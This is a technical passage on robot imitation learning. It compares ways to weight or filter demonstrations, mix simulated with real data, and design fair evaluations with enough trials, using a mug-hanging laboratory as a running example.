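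Both methods assume that a source with room for improvement is worth improving on, which is false if the source is bad. Parekh and colleagues gave Re-Mix 100 good and 50 poor demonstrations of block picking, and 20 good and 10 poor demonstrations for each of the drawer and the slider. Success fell on all five behaviours, significantly on four. In a similar test with 60 good and 30 poor demonstrations, Re-Mix raised the poor share from 33% to 53%. The reference policy's loss was 0.52 on the poor data and 0.93 on the good, so the poor data appeared to offer more room for improvement. The mug laboratory therefore shouldn't use Re-Mix to separate its clean successes from its failures.

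### Scoring individual demonstrations

Scoring methods rank individual demonstrations, so the laboratory can drop the worst ones even from a good source. Source weights can't do this because they apply to a whole source.

One kind of score measures consistency. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) uses the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how much knowing the state narrows down the action. It is high when demonstrators act consistently within each state but differently across states. A demonstration's score is the average of log(p(a|s)/p(a)) over its samples, where p(a|s) is how common the action is in that state and p(a) is how common it is overall.

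Suppose the gripper is left of the rack half the time and right of it otherwise, and 90% of the recorded movements steer towards the rack. Each direction then makes up half of all movements. With logarithms to base 2, a movement towards the rack contributes log(0.9/0.5) = 0.85, and one away from it contributes log(0.1/0.5) = −2.3. The bad movements therefore rank lowest without anybody labelling them. But if 90% of the novices steered the wrong way, the same formula would rank the good movements lowest, because it gives higher scores to what the majority did. It is therefore suitable for cleaning a mostly good dataset but risky for a pool with 60 good recordings in 1,010. The researchers tested it on simulated, one-armed and two-armed robots, using datasets that human experts had already graded for quality.

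The other kind of score estimates what a piece of data does to the policy. Let L* be the loss on the behaviour we care about and L_j the loss on group j of the data, with weight α_j. One training step moves the parameters from θ to θ' = θ − β·Σ_j α_j·∇L_j(θ), where β is the step size. By the chain rule, raising α_j changes L*(θ') at the rate

−β·∇L*(θ')·∇L_j(θ).

A group helps if its gradient points the same way as that of the behaviour we care about. Parekh and colleagues use this rule to find the best weights for learning each group, then use the resulting loss as the group's reference in a version of Re-Mix's third stage. With the 60 good and 30 poor demonstrations, their method gave the good data 94% of the weight. It beat Re-Mix significantly in two of the three block regions, but not on the drawer or the slider.

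They call these references the lowest achievable losses, which is hard to accept because Re-Mix's ordinary reference policy had reached lower ones. The references were 1.51 for the good data and 1.89 for the poor, compared with 0.93 and 0.52 for Re-Mix's policy. The method more likely worked because its estimates were higher for the poor data, so that group no longer seemed to have the most room for improvement.

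Influence functions extend the calculation from one training step to a fully trained policy. Removing sample j from n samples shifts the trained parameters by about H⁻¹·∇L_j/n, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of any quantity estimates how much removing the sample would change that quantity, without retraining. *CUPID* (2025) applies this to diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. It estimates each demonstration's influence on the policy's performance in test runs, and its experiments include filtering and selecting data for a real robot arm.

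Scoring data by the robot's performance takes robot time, but the imitation loss can be misleading. Parekh and colleagues point out that a robot can drop a ball into a large bin with sloppy actions, but tiny errors matter when it throws the ball at a moving target.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

In simulation, software can turn a few dozen human demonstrations into thousands by moving the objects and adapting the motions. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding simulated data helps on six real tasks, with 50 real demonstrations per task for a robot arm and 20 for a humanoid. The simulated data came from versions of the tasks with the same goals and kinds of object, but not exact copies of the real scenes, and from older simulations of other tasks. Adding it raised average success from 45% to 83%. One task, closing a cabinet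 door, went from 10% to 100%; excluding that task, the average rose from 52% to 80%. Adding only the older data also helped on all six tasks, though it was not designed for them.

The main setting is the share of real samples in each training batch. On the humanoid's cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, a real share of 1% gave 95% success. An equal split did worse, and cutting the real share to 0.5% and then 0.1% lowered success to 60%.

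Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, offer a rule for narrowing down what share of real data to use. With N real and M simulated demonstrations, the lower limit is N/(N+M), the share that results from pooling the files. The upper limit is √(N/M) if M is more than five times N. They advise raising both limits when the simulator differs a lot from reality. If the mug laboratory's 1,000 extra recordings were simulated, the rule would give a real share between 1% and 10%.

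The next table compares the rule with real shares that worked on real robots. The pushing rows show the settings of policies that performed well in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*.

| Task | Real | Simulated | Range from the rule | Real share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly, mug clean-up (Lei and colleagues) | 50 | about 3,000 | 1.6–13% | 1.6% |
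| Mug hanging (Lei and colleagues) | 50 | about 3,000 | 1.6–13% | 10% |
| Moving a cup (Maddukuri and colleagues) | 20 | 1,000 | 2–14% | 1% |
| Pushing | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5–7% | 0.5% |
| Pushing | 10 | 500 | 2–14% | 75% |
| Pushing | 50 | 2,000 | 2.4–16% | 75% |

The rule fits the experiments it came from, but not all the others. The pushing simulator's physics differed from reality, and its demonstrations came from a near-optimal planner instead of a person. These differences may explain the high shares of real data, but they can't explain why one pushing policy did well with only 0.5% real data. The best ratio is also hard to measure. Lei and colleagues ran 30 trials for each setting, and when the success rate is near one half, chance alone moves the result by about 9 percentage points either way.

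The rule's upper limit doubles when there are four times as many real demonstrations. The reasoning in the pushing study is consistent with this. Training mostly on a few real demonstrations leads to overfitting, and that risk falls as their number grows. The study's policies were also less sensitive to the ratio when there was more simulated data.

Adding simulated demonstrations helps less as the number of real ones grows. With 10, 50 and 150 real demonstrations, policies trained on real data alone succeeded in 2, 10 and 20 of 20 trials. The best mixtures of real and simulated data succeeded in 14 trials with 10 real demonstrations and 19 with 50. With 150, mixing lowered success slightly, within the margin of error. A follow-up used a second simulator in place of reality as the target. Doubling the data from the first simulator cut the error in predicted actions by about 18%, and doubling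 the target data cut it by about 33%. With 50 target demonstrations and 2,000 from the first simulator, one more target demonstration therefore reduced the error about as much as 80 more from the first simulator.

More simulated data still raised success in two other real-robot tests. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), going from one to five simulated demonstrations per real one raised the XR-1 policy's success rate from 80% to 90% on one difficult task and from 50% to 70% on another. The ACT policy stayed at 0% on both tasks at every ratio. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real demonstrations per task averaged 47% success with 400 simulated demonstrations added and 53% with 800. But on one task, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better than either mixture, possibly because simulated and real images still looked different.

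### Why the policy has to tell the sources apart

A simulated mug may slide more easily than a real one, so the right action in the simulator can be wrong on the robot. Lei and colleagues work out how a diffusion policy combines the two. At each step of generating an action, the real data's influence is

w·p_real / (w·p_real + (1−w)·p_sim),

where w is the real share in training, and p_real and p_sim measure how closely the current observation and half-finished action match each dataset. Suppose w is 0.1. If the network represents simulated and real images in completely different ways, p_sim is near 0 on the real robot. The real data's influence is then 1 and the simulation contributes nothing. If the network represents them identically and the actions are also similar at this stage, the influence is only 0.1 and the robot mostly moves as it would in the simulator. The useful case lies in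 between, where simulated examples are close enough to fill gaps but real ones dominate where they exist.

The pushing policies behaved this way. One was trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones, yet most of its actions on the real robot were closest to real examples. It used simulated examples mainly where the real data had gaps.

In the pushing study mentioned in the section on pooling, some visual difference between the two simulators helped only when their physics also differed. In that case, removing all visual differences lowered success, and adding an input that labels each sample's source restored it. When the physics matched, removing the visual differences helped. Lei and colleagues similarly found that, in two of their three tasks, policies did worse when only the physics differed than when the images differed too.

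Their own method supplies such a label and also trains the rest of the network's features to be similar across the two sources. In real trials of nut assembly, mug clean-up and mug hanging, policies trained on the 50 real demonstrations alone succeeded in 25 of 90 trials, compared with 46 for plain mixing and 63 for the new method. Both mixed results are biased upward because they use the best of three ratios for each task. At the worst ratio for mug clean-up, plain mixing succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, one fewer than with no simulated data.

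## Checking that the extra data helped

Suppose a policy trained on the mug laboratory's 10 demonstrations and 1,000 other recordings hangs the mug in 13 of 20 trials. To find out whether the recordings helped, the laboratory also has to train a policy on the 10 demonstrations alone, just as carefully.

### The runs to compare

A fair test takes four steps:

1. Tune behaviour cloning on the expert data alone.
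2. Clone the pooled data with equal weights.
3. Train the chosen method with the same network, computing time, number of settings tried and number of random seeds.
4. Repeat the comparison with fewer demonstrations and with more bad data.

Step 1 is easy to skimp on, and a weak baseline makes every method look better than it is. Li and colleagues found that weight decay alone closed most of the gap between cloning and ValueDICE, and that cloning did much worse when the network predicted a mean action and its spread from shared layers instead of a single action. They add that a stochastic policy should execute its mean action when tested. The tuning should also cover the number of training steps, because a cloned policy can get worse if training runs too long.

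Step 2 separates what the data contributes from what the method contributes. If the pooled clone does as well as the new method, the laboratory can drop the classifier. As a further control, the laboratory can shuffle the method's weights among the samples and train again. If the return stays the same, the weights carry no useful information about quality.

In step 3, trying more settings of a method tends to raise its best score, even if none of the settings is better than the others. Suppose the laboratory tries ten settings of a new method and one of cloning, and gives each policy 20 trials. If all eleven policies truly succeed 60% of the time, the best of the ten will still score about 76% on average. Running the winner again in fresh trials and reporting only those results corrects for this.

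Step 4 measures how many expert demonstrations the extra data replaces. Suppose policies cloned from 3, 6 and 10 expert demonstrations succeed 20%, 35% and 50% of the time, and the new method reaches 50% with 6 demonstrations plus the extra data. The extra data then replaces about four demonstrations, which the operator might record in an hour.

Varying the amount of bad data shows where a method breaks down. When Fan and colleagues combined 400 expert trajectories with 400 weaker ones, ISW-BC scored 96 and their own method, ILMAR, scored 97. With 1,600 weaker ones, ISW-BC fell to 77 and ILMAR to 93. The mug laboratory could run a similar test by adding recordings that end with a dropped mug, a few hundred at a time.

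The trials should include disturbances, such as a nudged mug or an unusual starting position, because a method's advantage may appear only under noise, as it did in Yoon and Seo's tests.

### Why rankings change between papers

The make-up of the extra data has the largest effect, and the same recipe can produce different mixtures on different robots. In the noisy-expert test, Li and colleagues plotted the states in the clean and mislabelled trajectories. The two sets overlapped heavily on the Hopper and Walker but only partly on the Ant and HalfCheetah. Pooling beat expert-only cloning only on the Ant and HalfCheetah.

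Rankings also depend on whether the trajectories are complete, since gaps can make ValueDICE, SMODICE and LobsDICE fail. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* tests methods on data with missing steps, and gives any run that crashes with a numerical error a score of 0 for the rest of training. This is reasonable, but a low average can then reflect a few crashes instead of poor performance in every run.

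Tuning a baseline can move it from last place to first. On the log of the expert's training, adding a gradient penalty to the classifier raised weighted cloning's score from 6% to 94% and DemoDICE's from 66% to 94%. Without the penalty, weighted cloning would have ranked far below the expert-only clone, which scored 38%.

Even the simplest baseline, cloning the expert data, scores differently from paper to paper. In three papers, it was trained on one expert trajectory from the same public benchmark for the same four robots. The average score was 21 in DWBC's first tests, 2 in the ILID paper by Yue and colleagues, and 3 in the paper by Hoang and colleagues. Gains over cloning in DWBC's first tests therefore can't be compared with those in the other two papers.

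Some differences between methods are noise. In Fan and colleagues' tests on the Walker with 1,600 weaker trajectories, DWBC's return was 2,120 and ISW-BC's was 1,926, but the standard deviations over five seeds were 329 and 522, so a rerun could easily reverse the order. Li and colleagues' weighted cloning scored 64% on the noisy-expert data in the January 2023 version of their paper and 69% in the published version. DWBC scored 62% in both, so weighted cloning's lead grew from two points to seven.

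### DWBC's record across papers

DWBC appears in enough papers to show these effects together. The table gives its average score over four simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100. Every test used one labelled expert trajectory.

| Test | Extra data | Expert-only clone | Clone of all the data | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWBC's first tests (2022) | 9 expert and 1,000 random trajectories | 21 | 9 | 51 |
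| Li and colleagues | Log of the expert's training | 38 | 92 | 44 |
| Li and colleagues | 10 clean and 5 mislabelled expert trajectories | 38 | 35 | 62 |
| Yue and colleagues | 1,000 random trajectories | 2 | 10 | 37 |
| Fan and colleagues | 400 expert and 100 weaker trajectories | Not tested | 98 | 66 |
| Fan and colleagues | 400 expert and 1,600 weaker trajectories | Not tested | 71 | 76 |

DWBC beats behavioral cloning on all the data in four rows and loses in the two where cloning scores above 90. DWBC's scores range from 37 to 76, while cloning's range from 9 to 98, so how the two compare depends mostly on how well plain cloning works on the chosen data.

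The choice of robots also affects how methods rank. Fan and colleagues used a Humanoid instead of the HalfCheetah. DWBC came within two points of the expert on the Ant and the Hopper with every mixture, but never scored above 53 on the Humanoid or the Walker. With 1,600 weaker trajectories, it was the best of six methods on the Ant and the Hopper, so it would have ranked first on a benchmark with only those two robots.

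Expert trajectories hidden in the extra data also help DWBC. Two papers tested it with ten labelled demonstrations on a task where a robot hand turns a pen. Policies cloned from the expert demonstrations alone scored about 40 in both papers. DWBC scored 93 in its first tests, where the extra data mixed 90 expert trajectories with 1,000 weak ones, but only 36 in Yue and colleagues' tests, where the extra data was 1,000 low-quality trajectories.

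Later papers' summaries give a much simpler picture. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023), which generates artificial training samples, called DWBC state of the art and built on it. In 2025, Hoang and colleagues left plain DWBC out of their comparison because ILID had outperformed it. But ILID had scored lower than DWBC on the Hopper, 69 to 78, and it failed on the hand tasks in Hoang and colleagues' tests, so its results there don't show how DWBC would have done.

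### Choosing settings without running the robot

Every method in these comparisons has settings to choose, such as the gradient penalty, the threshold δ or the strength of a penalty α. Held-out action error predicts return poorly, so the obvious way to choose them from recordings alone, holding out a demonstration and picking the policy that best predicts its actions, is unreliable.

Average error can mislead because it treats all steps alike. Suppose a robot arm has to hang a mug. Policy A errs in 2% of steps, always while the arm moves through empty space, where the next step corrects the mistake. Policy B errs in only 1% of steps, but these are the two steps in which the gripper closes on the mug, so it never hangs the mug despite having half of A's error.

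Held-out demonstrations also contain only states that the operator visits. ILID and the DICE methods improve what the robot does after a mistake, so testing on held-out demonstrations can't measure their main benefit.

Fan and colleagues provide weak evidence that prediction error can be a poor guide to a policy's score. When they adjusted the weights only to make the policy predict the demonstrations better, it scored 59, compared with 71 for a policy cloned from the pooled data without weights. They attribute the lower score to unstable training, and they measured prediction on the training demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how much the measure itself contributed. Held-out error is still good enough to choose the weight decay roughly and to reject policies that have learned nothing.

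DWBC's classifier can also rank policies, because it takes the policy's log-probability as an input. Each candidate policy's score is the classifier's average output on the expert samples, using that policy's log-probabilities. In DWBC's first tests, these scores put nine policies in nearly the right order on each of three simulated tasks. But the score still depends only on the probability each policy gives the expert's actions in the expert's states, so it can't measure recovery either. The nine policies also came from three methods and three datasets, so they would have been easier to tell apart than policies trained with nearby settings of one method.

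The classifier's loss on held-out data is a more sensible guide for choosing its settings. In Yoon and Seo's 2026 experiments, adding an extra classifier term lowered this loss and raised the return. This is a single comparison, but it concerns the quantity the weights depend on.

A more direct check is whether good recordings get higher weights. Fan and colleagues compared ILMAR's weights with the true rewards in their hardest mixture. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the samples in the same order, was 0.79 on the Ant and 0.72 on the Humanoid. The mug laboratory has no rewards, but somebody can watch the 25 recordings with the highest average weight, which takes an hour and needs no robot. If 50 of the 1,000 recordings are clean successes and the weights are useless, only one or two of those 25 will be successes. If 15 are, the classifier is working.

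Another option is to use settings that already worked unchanged on many tasks. Yue and colleagues used the same ILID settings for all 21 of their tasks, apart from the type of network used for images. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* also reports results from nearly fixed settings. This is an advantage over a method that scores slightly better but needs new settings for each task. Recent methods such as ContraDICE and RAIL still needed some tuning.

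If only a few real trials are possible, the laboratory should use these checks to cut the candidates to two, including the tuned expert-only clone. Even a crude simulator can help with that choice if the simulated task has a similar split of 10 good and 1,000 mixed recordings. Testing eight settings five times each would waste the trials, because the best score would mostly reflect luck.

Both policies should start from the same marked mug positions, in alternating order, so that changes in the light or wear on the gripper affect them equally. The person scoring shouldn't know which policy is running. Recording how far each attempt got (grasped, lifted, reached the rack, hung) also helps, because a policy that always reaches the rack is better than one that never lifts the mug, even if neither has succeeded yet.

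### How many trials it takes

Suppose the expert-only clone truly succeeds 60% of the time and the new policy 75%. A single trial with success rate p has variance p(1−p), which is 0.24 for the clone and 0.1875 for the new policy. After n trials of each, the measured difference has a standard error of

√((0.24 + 0.1875)/n) = √(0.4275/n).

The usual standard counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting 0.15 = 2.8·√(0.4275/n) gives n ≈ 150, so the laboratory needs about 150 trials of each policy. At three minutes a trial, all 300 take 15 hours of robot time.

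If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 75%, the expected result over 20 trials each is 12 successes against 15. The worse policy comes out ahead about 12% of the time and ties about 8% of the time. So 20 trials are often enough to pick the better policy, but far too few to show that it is better. With 50 trials each, the worse policy comes out ahead only about 4% of the time.

Larger gaps in success rate take far fewer trials to detect. Telling 45% from 75% takes about 38 trials of each policy. Testing both policies from the same starting positions also reduces the number of trials needed, because a hard position is hard for both. If the two outcomes at the same position have a correlation of 0.5, about 75 trials of each policy are enough to tell 60% from 75%.

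These figures compare two trained policies, and retraining the same method with another seed gives a different policy. If the true success rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between two equally good methods, with one training run of each, has a standard deviation of 14 points. Running more trials of each policy doesn't reduce this, but spreading the trials over five training runs of each method reduces it to about 6 points.

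### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Nearly all the weight is on expert samples | The classifier has memorised the demonstrations, or the pool contains nothing expert-like |
| The weights are nearly uniform | The classifier trained too briefly or with too strong a penalty, or the datasets really are alike |
| The weights change a lot between seeds | There are too few expert samples |
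| The value function diverges | Some recordings have missing steps |
| The return is below that of expert-only cloning | Wrong actions in the expert's states still carry weight |
| The action error is good but the return is poor | The policy fails at a few decisive steps, or can't recover after drifting |
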